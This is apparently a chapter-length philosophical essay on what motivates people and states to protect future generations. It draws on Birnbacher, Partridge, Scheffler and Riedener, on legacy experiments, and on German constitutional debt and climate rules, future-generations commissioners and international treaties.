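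Care exaggerates how little we know of future people's interests. Partridge (1995), in *Posterity and the "Strains of Commitment"*, points out that they will have human bodies, have a sense of themselves and of right and wrong, and depend on working ecosystems and institutions. So we know, for example, that they will need clean water. Care's point about love still holds, though, because we can know what people need without loving them. Andina and Sacco (2023), in *Feeling Emotions for Future People*, also attribute our weak feelings for future people to their being indeterminate and unlike us. They are more hopeful than Care, and outline how citizens of liberal democracies might develop emotions that would motivate them to act.

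Birnbacher has a good answer to the argument about community bonding, because his account doesn't require a bond between us and people in 2300. A historian, for example, exchanges ideas with her living colleagues, feels loyal to the university they share, and wants it to flourish long after all of them are dead. The living members satisfy Care's condition, and their loyalty can still benefit members they will never meet.

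Birnbacher's reply answers Care's pessimism only for the later members of existing groups, not for people outside them. Carbon dioxide from a German power station also warms Bangladesh, and neither patriotism nor love of one's university gives anybody in Germany a reason to protect Bangladeshis in 2300. Humanity is the only group that includes everyone whom today's emissions will harm. Birnbacher himself considers loyalty to humanity a weak motive, and it is very close to the unbounded sense of shared fate that Care thought we lack.

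Partridge, whose work on self-transcendence Birnbacher uses, eventually agreed "reluctantly" with Care. He pointed out that the American national debt had grown from one to four trillion dollars in the 1980s, and that the country kept producing nuclear waste and greenhouse gases despite scientists' warnings. These facts show that Americans did not provide for later generations, but not that they were incapable of doing so. Partridge distinguished what people can do now from what they could become able to do. He cited the builders of Chartres cathedral and the American national parks as proof that people sometimes work for a future they will not see. To make this more common, he proposed better teaching of history and critical thinking, and policies that also benefit people alive today.

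*Climate Change Justice*, a paper drawing on Rawls, proposes a different solution to the motivation problem. It argues that belonging to an "intergenerational cooperative union" is good for the members themselves. This is close to the last of Birnbacher's indirect motives, in which people work for the future partly because doing so improves their own lives.

### Finding meaning in a chain of generations

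Birnbacher thinks that secularisation and an excess of purely economic goals have left many people in rich countries looking for meaning in their lives. Working for the future can provide it, because it lets them see themselves as members of a chain of generations, grateful to those before and responsible to those after. Even a modest contribution is enough. A volunteer who plants oaks, for example, may value her afternoon more because others planted the trees she walks under. Birnbacher expects the feeling to be strongest when a group shares it, and he cites Stendhal's remark that nothing elevates the soul like the habit of sacrificing the present to the future.

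Partridge considers the wish for self-transcendence a basic human need. He draws on the social psychology of George Herbert Mead and John Dewey to argue that a self develops only through dealings with other people, so caring about things outside oneself is part of a healthy personality. He also thinks knowing we will die makes us want our influence to last, as bequests and the Nobel Prize show. In his view, people who care about nothing beyond themselves become alienated or narcissistic, and deserve pity as well as blame.

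Partridge tests his claim against the pleasure-seeker. He first considers Hugh Hefner, the publisher of *Playboy*, but finds that even Hefner set up a foundation concerned with civil liberties. He then invents a rich, charming man who cares only about his own satisfaction, and admits that he can offer only a "suspicion" that such a life would become confining. Hefner is a bigger problem for him than the invented man, because if supporting civil liberties is enough for self-transcendence, a person can meet the need entirely through causes that benefit people alive today. Even if everyone has this need, it might not lead anyone to think about the distant future.

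Nothing that happens in our lifetime can disappoint a hope for the distant future, and Birnbacher acknowledges that in this respect the motive resembles religious faith. This makes it durable, but also open to abuse by anyone who promises a glorious future. He says Marxism shows that possibly illusory hopes can strongly motivate people. The motive also rests on the assumption that our descendants will belong to the same moral community and carry on our work. This becomes less certain as more generations separate us from them.

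Birnbacher says here that the lack of any test makes the motive more robust, which seems to conflict with his earlier point that people lose motivation when they cannot tell whether their actions will have any effect. Both can be true if they apply to people who want different things. Someone who wants to prevent a flood in 2300 needs to believe that her efforts will help, while someone who wants to belong to a great undertaking may be satisfied with taking part and then has less reason to check whether it does any good.

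### Scheffler on a world without successors

Partridge asks readers to imagine that the sun will explode in two hundred years. Nobody they love will be harmed, yet he expects most of them to find the prospect dreadful. The American philosopher Samuel Scheffler built a more ambitious argument on a similar case in *Death and the Afterlife* (2013), where "afterlife" means the people who will live after us. The case comes from P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, in which humans have become infertile and lose interest in many ordinary activities because they know they are the last generation. Scheffler thinks we would react similarly, because much of what we value depends on there being people after us. By contrast, nobody treats it as a catastrophe that everyone now alive will die. He concludes that the existence of people we will never know "matters more to us than our own survival".

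If he is right, people already have a powerful motive to care about the future but haven't noticed it. Hiller (2023), in *Valuing the "Afterlife"*, argues that this conclusion doesn't follow. He imagines a traveller crossing a desert with a dozen apples, a dozen oranges and no water. Having both kinds of fruit is worth 110 to her, having only the oranges is worth 100, and having nothing is worth 0. If she loses the apples and then the oranges, she loses 10 in value the first time and 100 the second. But this doesn't make oranges more valuable than apples. The second loss is disastrous because it leaves her with nothing, and the figures would be the same if she had lost the oranges first.

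Like the traveller after both losses, the people in James's novel are going to die and nobody will come after them, so we cannot tell from their despair which of the two matters more. To find out, Hiller says, we would have to ask people whether they would choose ordinary lives followed by later generations or indefinitely long lives with no successors. He suspects that many would choose the long lives, but regards this as a question for social scientists. He also notes that the characters hoard goods because no younger people will look after them in old age, which is a selfish reason for distress. Some of their despair might come from the sudden collapse of their plans.

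Hiller's criticism defeats Scheffler's ranking, but Birnbacher doesn't need the ranking, only a motive that mortal people actually have. Distress at the thought of having no successors is such a motive, even if it would be weaker in people who could live for ever. This motive is limited, because wanting humanity to continue is different from wanting later people to live well. A reader who dreads Partridge's exploding sun may be content with a future in which people survive on a much hotter planet. James's novel is also about the absence of the very next generation, so it is weaker evidence of concern for people centuries away than Partridge's example is.

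### Riedener on caring less

Birnbacher and Partridge expect concern for the distant future to enrich people's lives. In *Authenticity, Meaning and Alienation*, the philosopher Stefan Riedener argues that caring as much about people in the far future as about our contemporaries would make our lives less authentic and less meaningful. He is arguing against longtermism, which he defines as the view that what we ought to do nearly always depends on the very long-term effects of our actions.

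Riedener's argument about authenticity begins with Leah, who teaches Zen but finds meditation tedious and doesn't really believe the philosophy. He considers her life inauthentic because she promotes something whose value she doesn't appreciate. He assumes that a good life contains objective goods, such as friendship, art and virtue, and that in the far future these will take forms we can't imagine. People might enjoy "schmusic", for instance, in which performers move magnets around an audience that can sense magnetic fields. Anyone who worked to promote such goods now would be in Leah's position.

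Riedener's argument about meaning compares two parents. Egan donates sperm, and Djamila raises the resulting child, Imani, with great care. Imani has a good life. Riedener thinks this gives more meaning to Djamila's life than to Egan's, because Imani's friendships, virtues and love of music reflect Djamila's character and efforts. He holds that good results add meaning to a person's life to the extent that they express who that person is. Our effects on people in the far future depend on so many accidents that we would be related to those people much as Egan is to Imani.

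The first argument has little force against Birnbacher, because he and Riedener are writing about different periods. Riedener uses "the far future" to mean something like ten or a hundred thousand years from now, and he counts people in the next couple of hundred years as contemporaries. People in 2300 will live only a little later than that. Even if their taste in music differs from ours, they will need food and dry land, and we can appreciate the value of both. Riedener also accepts that his argument would fail if pleasure were all that mattered in a life, since we understand pleasure well enough.

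The second argument is harder to dismiss, because accidents accumulate over three centuries too. A mason at Chartres left stones that still show his skill, but nobody will ever trace a slight reduction in carbon dioxide to the commuter who gave up her car. On Riedener's account, her sacrifice adds little meaning to her life even if it does more good than the mason's work. Birnbacher could reply that people also find meaning in joining a common effort, whether or not anyone can identify their share. This seems true of some people, but those who want to leave a personal mark will choose to endow a library over reducing their emissions.

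Riedener thinks we should do much more for the future than we do now, and he allows that the long-term flourishing of humanity may be a goal we can value for its own sake. Someone who adopted that goal would have a motive of the first kind Birnbacher describes, with humanity rather than Bach as its object.

### Experiments on the wish to leave a legacy

In *How Will I Be Remembered?*, Zaval, Markowitz and Weber (2015) tested a related motive, the wish to leave a positive legacy. In the main experiment, they asked about half of 312 Americans to write a short essay on what they wanted future generations to remember them for, while the others wrote nothing. All of them could then give part of a $10 bonus they might receive to an environmental charity. The essay writers gave $3.34 on average and the others $2.31. The writers also expressed somewhat stronger intentions to act on climate change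 over the following month (3.05 against 2.73 on a scale from 1 to 6).

This counts to some extent against Birnbacher's doubt that the thought of being remembered motivates ordinary people. But the control group had no writing task, so an essay on some other serious subject might have had a similar effect. The evidence that a stronger legacy motive explained the larger donations was only marginal. Zaval and colleagues measured everything within minutes and left the question of how long the effect lasts to later research. In follow-up experiments, they found signs that thinking about one's legacy changes behaviour only when people feel some control over the outcome, as Birnbacher's remarks on control beliefs suggest.

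*Activating the legacy motive mitigates intergenerational discounting in the climate game*, by Hurlstone, Price and colleagues, reports an experiment on groups instead of individuals. They put 180 people at an Australian university into groups of six and gave each player $40 to spend and $45 to protect. In each of ten rounds, a player could pay $0, $2 or $4 into a climate account. If the group collected $120, it averted "dangerous climate change". Otherwise each player had a 90 per cent chance of losing the $45. In ten groups, successful players would receive the $45 in cash the next day. In another ten, the experimenters would spend it on planting trees, which would mostly benefit later generations. The last ten groups also played for trees, but during the game they read three messages reminding them that they would die, that future people are powerless, and that earlier generations had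 made sacrifices for them in the Second World War.

Cooperation was high when players could win cash and much lower when they played for trees, but the messages restored it. Since players read all three messages, the result doesn't show which of them worked. Players could also see one another's contributions after each round, so some may have responded to the messages partly because they wanted to look decent in front of the group. That would also be an indirect motive, but it depends on being observed.

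A legacy can benefit people beyond one's own children. In four preregistered studies with 3,656 participants, Paek, Goya-Tocchetto and Wade-Benzoni found that people who reflected on how their lives would affect future generations allocated more of their wealth to collective causes. Syropoulos, Kraft-Todd and colleagues (2023) list five papers in which prompting people to think about their legacy increased some form of support for the environment. They describe the evidence for such approaches as suggestive but limited, and the findings on feelings of responsibility to future generations as more mixed.

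It is less clear how far ahead the participants were thinking. The essay task referred to "future generations" without a date and suggested writing about skills one would teach to others, which brings to mind people one will meet. The climate game did not specify when its trees would benefit people. Wade-Benzoni fixed the date in an earlier experiment, which Hurlstone and colleagues describe. She gave university staff $7 to divide between themselves and a later participant, whose share would grow by half. They left less for someone who would take part in six months than for someone who would take part the same day.

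## Can people and states bind themselves to protect the future?

Parental love, group loyalty and the search for meaning can all weaken just when people need them. Birnbacher therefore adds self-binding, in which people who expect their motives to fail make it harder or impossible for themselves to depart from their principles later. The standard example comes from the *Odyssey*. Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens, whose singing lures sailors to their deaths, so he has his crew plug their own ears with wax and tie him to the mast, and they tie him tighter when he begs to be released.

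People can bind themselves by removing an option, as Ulysses did, or by attaching a penalty to it. A commuter who sells her car can no longer drive to work. If she keeps the car but promises to pay a friend 50 euros each time she drives it, she can still drive but has an indirect motive not to.

Self-binding is internal when the restraint comes from within the person or society, and external when an outside agency imposes it. Individuals and collectives can each use both forms, so Birnbacher distinguishes four cases.

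### Conscience and outside help

Individuals bind themselves internally through guilt and shame. Birnbacher remarks that even an extreme egoist who has acquired a conscience has to take its penalties into account. Christoph Baumgartner, from whom Birnbacher takes the low cost hypothesis, built a remedy for the motivation problem on this idea. Baumgartner holds that people can reshape their moral identity, the values by which they define themselves, by having intense moral experiences and then reflecting on them. For example, a commuter who spends a summer helping families after a flood might feel ashamed to drive to work afterwards.

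Birnbacher doubts that people can bind themselves this way, because they can't produce experiences that shape their values at will and rarely change their basic values on purpose. Even a conscience strong enough to form part of someone's identity can give way to temptation. Teachers may be able to arrange such experiences for their pupils, but the pupils would not then be binding themselves.

Birnbacher considers external self-binding more effective for individuals. Some gambling addicts have asked for a legal right to make casinos around the world turn them away. A smoker who wants to quit can tell his friends, so that they will mock him if he starts again. In his chapter for Düwell, Bos and van Steenbergen's *Towards the Ethics of a Green Future* (2018), he adds the example of giving to a charity by standing order, so that the payments continue after the donor's enthusiasm has passed.

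The state is the obvious outside agency to which people can hand control to protect the distant future. Birnbacher thinks this is often rational even for people with strong wills. A fuel tax spares a commuter the daily effort of restraint. It also makes others drive less, so her contribution is less likely to be futile, and it stops them from leaving the sacrifice to her. Institutions also allow a division of labour, in which people who care about forests look after them and economists look after capital. Surveys repeatedly find that many citizens want to conserve nature but few will volunteer to do it.

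Delegating to politicians is less reliable than Ulysses' delegation to his crew. The crew could enforce his orders because they couldn't hear the Sirens' song, but politicians who want to win the next election face much the same temptations as their voters. People can also use delegation as an excuse for not acting themselves. *The delegated authority model misused as a strategy of disengagement* (2016) observes that many people regard climate change as solely a job for governments and international bodies, although these bodies are failing to do it.

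### Germany's debt rules

Birnbacher is more optimistic about internal self-binding by societies than by individuals. A society can educate its young people to value foresight, and they will then put pressure on politicians. It can also pass laws, though he notes that these can work against the future, as when established social rights make it harder to reduce the national debt. He has most confidence in constitutions and the independent courts that enforce them, because constitutions are harder to change than ordinary laws and also commit later politicians. He also counts representative democracy as a safeguard, since members of parliament need not follow their voters' instructions, but this helps only if they are more far-sighted than their voters, which he leaves open.

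The Paris paper gives two examples from the German constitution, the Basic Law. One is Article 115, which at that time limited the federal government's new borrowing to the amount it planned to invest, so that later taxpayers would inherit assets along with the debts. But governments could borrow more to counter an economic disturbance, and "investment" was defined broadly. Public debt rose from under 20 per cent of annual output in 1970 to over 60 per cent by 2005.

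In 2009 parliament replaced this rule with the "debt brake", which limits the federal government's deficit, adjusted for the business cycle, to 0.35 per cent of output. Public debt fell from about 80 per cent of output in 2010 to about 60 per cent in 2019, though growth and low interest rates also contributed. Parliament then used the brake's emergency exception every year from 2020 to 2023.

In November 2023, Germany's Federal Constitutional Court applied the debt brake to void the government's transfer of 60 billion euros of unused pandemic credit into its climate fund. Two protections for later generations conflicted, because the limit on the debt they inherit blocked spending that would have reduced the warming they inherit.

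In March 2025, Germany's parliament loosened the debt brake. It exempted most defence spending above 1 per cent of GDP, allowed the federal states small deficits, and created a separate 500-billion-euro fund for infrastructure and climate neutrality. The outgoing parliament passed the amendment after an election, because the parties behind it would have lacked the required two-thirds majority in the new one. That requirement had delayed the change but did not prevent it. Whether the change helps or harms later generations depends on how the money is spent, which a numerical limit on borrowing does not determine.

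### Article 20a and the climate order

Article 20a, which Germany added to its constitution in 1994, commits the state to protecting the natural foundations of life, "also in responsibility for future generations". It sets no figures, and it had little visible effect on climate policy until the Federal Constitutional Court's order of 24 March 2021. The Climate Change Act of 2019 required Germany to cut its emissions to 55 per cent below their 1990 level by 2030, but did not specify clearly enough what would happen after that. The Court started from a government advisory council's estimate of how much carbon dioxide Germany could still emit. The emissions permitted up to 2030 would have used up most of this budget. Today's young people would then have had to accept drastic restrictions on almost everything they do, and the Court held that this endangered their constitutional freedoms.

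Within two months of the order's publication, parliament raised the 2030 target to 65 per cent and moved the date for climate neutrality from 2050 to 2045. In this case, a constitutional clause, a court and an independent advisory body worked together much as Birnbacher had hoped.

But the Court protected only the rights of living people. It held that the state has a general duty to protect future generations, but that people not yet born have no constitutional rights of their own for anyone to enforce. Birnbacher prefers a broader reading by the constitutional lawyer Hasso Hofmann, under which the state may not do to later generations by law what it may not do to the living. On the Court's reading, a harm that begins in 2200 would be much harder to challenge, because no one alive today will suffer it.

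The order also had limited effects. In January 2022, the Court refused to hear complaints that demanded stricter climate laws from individual federal states. In 2024, parliament replaced the rule that made each ministry correct excess emissions in its own sector every year with one that counts emissions from all sectors together over several years. The national targets remained, but it became harder to hold any one minister responsible for missing them.

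### Advisers and commissioners

Birnbacher would also like commissions, research institutes and expert councils to act as a collective conscience, because lobbying and election campaigns often stop politicians from doing so. He concedes that governments may need twenty or thirty years to act on a warning, as they did with greenhouse gases. Some of the delay is reasonable, since experts can be wrong. In the 1980s, many Germans expected acid rain to destroy their forests, but it did much less damage than they feared.

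Birnbacher insists that these bodies may only advise. He thinks giving them executive or legislative powers would be undemocratic, because experts would make decisions that belong to the people and their elected representatives. In *Klimaethik*, he applies the same limit to his own profession, so moral philosophers may advise elected bodies but not take over their power. In his 2018 chapter in Düwell and colleagues, he adds that such decisions should not be left to scientists because calling something a risk means judging that the possible outcome would be bad, which is a question of values. He therefore thinks advice to governments should include advocacy for later generations, much as town planners often hear advocates for children.

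The political scientist Jörg Tremmel goes further, proposing a fourth branch of government alongside parliament, the executive and the courts. He made the proposal in a summary for *Gerechtigkeit und Verantwortung angesichts des Klimawandels* (2023), a public hearing of the German Ethics Council on justice and climate change.

Several countries have tried something in between, an office that represents future generations but cannot legislate. Wales created a Future Generations Commissioner by an act of 2015, and the office continued when Derek Walker succeeded its first holder, Sophie Howe, in 2023. The commissioner reviews the work of public bodies and makes recommendations, and a body that rejects one must give its reasons. Howe campaigned against a motorway around Newport, and the Welsh government abandoned the plan in 2019. The government also cited the cost, so it is unclear how much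 her opposition contributed.

Hungary's parliament elected a separate commissioner for future generations in 2008, with powers to investigate and to take part in court cases. A new constitution that came into force in 2012 strengthened the commitment to preserving natural resources for future generations, but the same reform made the independent commissioner one of a general ombudsman's deputies. The Israeli parliament set up a similar commission in 2001 and let it lapse when its only commissioner's term ended in 2006. In both countries, the politicians these offices were supposed to restrain kept control over them. An office that only advises respects Birnbacher's limit, but politicians can easily weaken it once its advice becomes inconvenient.

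### Treaties, a bank and a court

States bind themselves externally when they give treaties or international bodies some control over what they do. Birnbacher's model is the European Central Bank, which carries out its policies independently of national governments. This seems to conflict with his rule that experts should only advise. He could reply that elected governments gave the bank a narrow task by treaty. But its main task is to keep prices stable, and anyone can check within a few years whether it has succeeded. Nobody could give an independent agency an equally clear instruction about the welfare of people in 2300, and the vaguer its instructions were, the more political power its experts would have.

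His other examples in 2006 were the Maastricht Treaty and the Kyoto Protocol. Maastricht limits government deficits to 3 per cent of annual output and public debt to 60 per cent. By then, France and Germany had broken the deficit limit for several years, and in 2003 other member governments had suspended the proceedings against them. The European Union later suspended the limits during the pandemic, replaced the detailed rules in 2024, and allowed extra borrowing for defence in 2025.

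Under the Kyoto Protocol, industrialised countries agreed to cut their emissions between 2008 and 2012 to an average of 5 per cent below 1990 levels. The countries that remained met their combined target, helped by the collapse of heavy industry in Eastern Europe in the early 1990s. But the United States never ratified the treaty, Canada withdrew when it was far above its target, and China and India had no binding targets. Global carbon dioxide emissions rose by about half between 1990 and 2012. An amendment setting new targets for 2013 to 2020 came into force only on 31 December 2020. Langer, in a dissertation on climate action, describes the later Paris Agreement as a shift from a legally binding structure to a voluntary scheme. The United States has now left that agreement twice, most recently in January 2026.

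The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out the gases that were destroying the ozone layer, did much better. In his 2018 chapter in Düwell and colleagues, Birnbacher explains that producers had to make only small changes and that the benefits were expected soon. Treaties therefore seem to work best where the motivation problem is mildest. The chapter still presents the central bank as a model, but its passage on treaties and international bodies no longer mentions Kyoto or Maastricht.

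Birnbacher also recommends considering a global court for future issues, an idea he takes from Edith Brown Weiss. He thinks it could expose policies that endanger future people, even if it had no power to punish governments. No such court exists. May Thorseth and Fabian Schuppert note, in the volume by Düwell and colleagues, that the International Court of Justice never used its environmental chamber. In July 2025, however, the same court advised that states have legal duties to protect the climate. The opinion is not binding, but lawyers can cite it against governments, which is close to the role Birnbacher had in mind.

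### Who binds whom?

Birnbacher calls external self-binding a kind of "self-paternalism". Paternalism means restricting people for their own good, and a common objection to it is that somebody else decides what is good for them. He thinks this objection doesn't apply to Ulysses, because Ulysses imposes the restriction on himself.

That defence doesn't carry over easily to states. Birnbacher cites *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979), by the political theorist Jon Elster, for his point about constitutions. But by *Ulysses Unbound* (2000), Elster had come to think that constitutions often bind people other than their authors. He quotes the Norwegian historian Jens Arup Seip's remark that in politics people try to bind others, never themselves. The politicians who adopted the debt brake in 2009, for example, gave the federal government until 2016 to comply fully and the federal states until 2020,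 by which time many of those politicians had left office.

After several generations, none of the people a constitution binds will have helped write it, so one can't justify Article 20a to voters in 2090 by saying that they imposed it on themselves. But if the article stops them from ruining the climate for people in 2300, it isn't paternalistic either, because it protects others from them. It needs the same justification as any law against harming third parties. Birnbacher can supply one, since he thinks that voters in 2090 will have the same duty to later people as we do, and the constitution would only hold them to that duty.

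This answer covers the duty but not our judgment about how best to fulfil it. People in 2090 will know more than we do, and a detailed rule may prevent them from using what they know. Within sixteen years, two-thirds of parliament thought the debt brake needed revision. In *Tremmel Research Highlights*, a summary of his publications, Tremmel raises the concerns that long-lived constitutions limit the sovereignty of later citizens and may reduce their welfare. He concludes that very rigid constitutions are incompatible with intergenerational justice, and recommends commissions that would consider reforms at fixed intervals. These concerns make a general duty like the one in Article 20a easier to defend than a fixed percentage, though it leaves more for judges to decide.

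Such limits may also be hard to introduce. *Climate change and motivation*, a chapter in Birnbacher and Thorseth's *The Politics of Sustainability* (2015), holds that judicial review of laws is crucial for climate policy because some democracies will probably refuse to join an international agreement. It also argues that the norms of liberal democracy can't justify the institutional change this would require. The German order of 2021 is a partial counterexample, because the judges used ordinary constitutional rights and an article that elected representatives had passed. However, they could do so only because the plaintiffs were alive.

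### When a majority binds everyone

Oliver Hauser, David Rand, Alexander Peysakhovich and Martin Nowak tested binding decisions in an experiment, published as "Cooperating with the future" in *Nature* in 2014. Groups of five people, recruited online, represented successive generations. Each group received a pool of 100 units, from which each member could take up to 20 and exchange them for money. If the group took no more than 50 units in total, the pool was refilled for the next group. If it took more, all later groups got nothing. After each generation there was a 70 per cent chance that another would follow.

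When players decided individually, they almost always destroyed the pool. Most took no more than their sustainable share of 10 units, but a few greedy players were enough to destroy it. If four players take 10 units each and the fifth takes 20, the total is 60, which is over the sustainable limit of 50, and the pool is gone.

In another version, each player voted on how much everyone should take, and the median vote applied to all five. If three players vote for 10 and two for 20, the median is 10, the group takes 50 units, and the pool survives. Groups that voted this way consistently preserved the pool. Voting restrained the greedy minority and reassured players who would hold back only if the others did. When the vote bound only some of the players, it failed because the rest could still take 20 units each, a defect the Kyoto Protocol shared.

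In 2018, Colin Camerer and colleagues published repetitions of 21 social-science experiments from *Nature* and *Science*, and they confirmed the main finding of 13, including this one. Related work supports giving future generations a representative. In an experiment by Yoshio Kamijo and colleagues (2017), 28 per cent of participants chose a sustainable option under ordinary conditions, compared with 60 per cent when one member of the group was assigned to speak for an imaginary future generation.

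These experiments support Birnbacher's case for delegation, because many people will accept a limit that also applies to everyone else. They support constitutional self-binding less well, because each generation in Hauser's game held its own vote and could not bind the next. The pool survived because every generation contained a majority in favour of restraint, and the amount they gave up was small. The players also knew exactly how much they could safely take, which no one knows about the climate.

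In the transcript of the Deutscher Ethikrat's hearing on 23 February 2023, Birnbacher also regards public support as a precondition. He told the council that people may profess solidarity with future generations without being ready to act or accept burdens for them. In the discussion, he said that governments can't take bold steps on climate unless public opinion supports them through social norms, as it came to do with smoking. He said prominent people could help establish such norms by their example. He thought a state could bind itself externally only with that support, and again mentioned the debt brake, which parliament loosened two years later. He hoped for new constitutional complaints, because earlier ones had been surprisingly successful in getting politicians to act.

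At the same hearing, the psychologist Cornelia Betsch presented survey results suggesting that some of this support already exists unnoticed. According to her summary for the Deutscher Ethikrat, about 50 per cent of respondents were willing to eat a more plant-based diet, but they assumed that only about 30 per cent were. Like the hesitant players in Hauser's experiment, some of them may be holding back because they underestimate other people's willingness.
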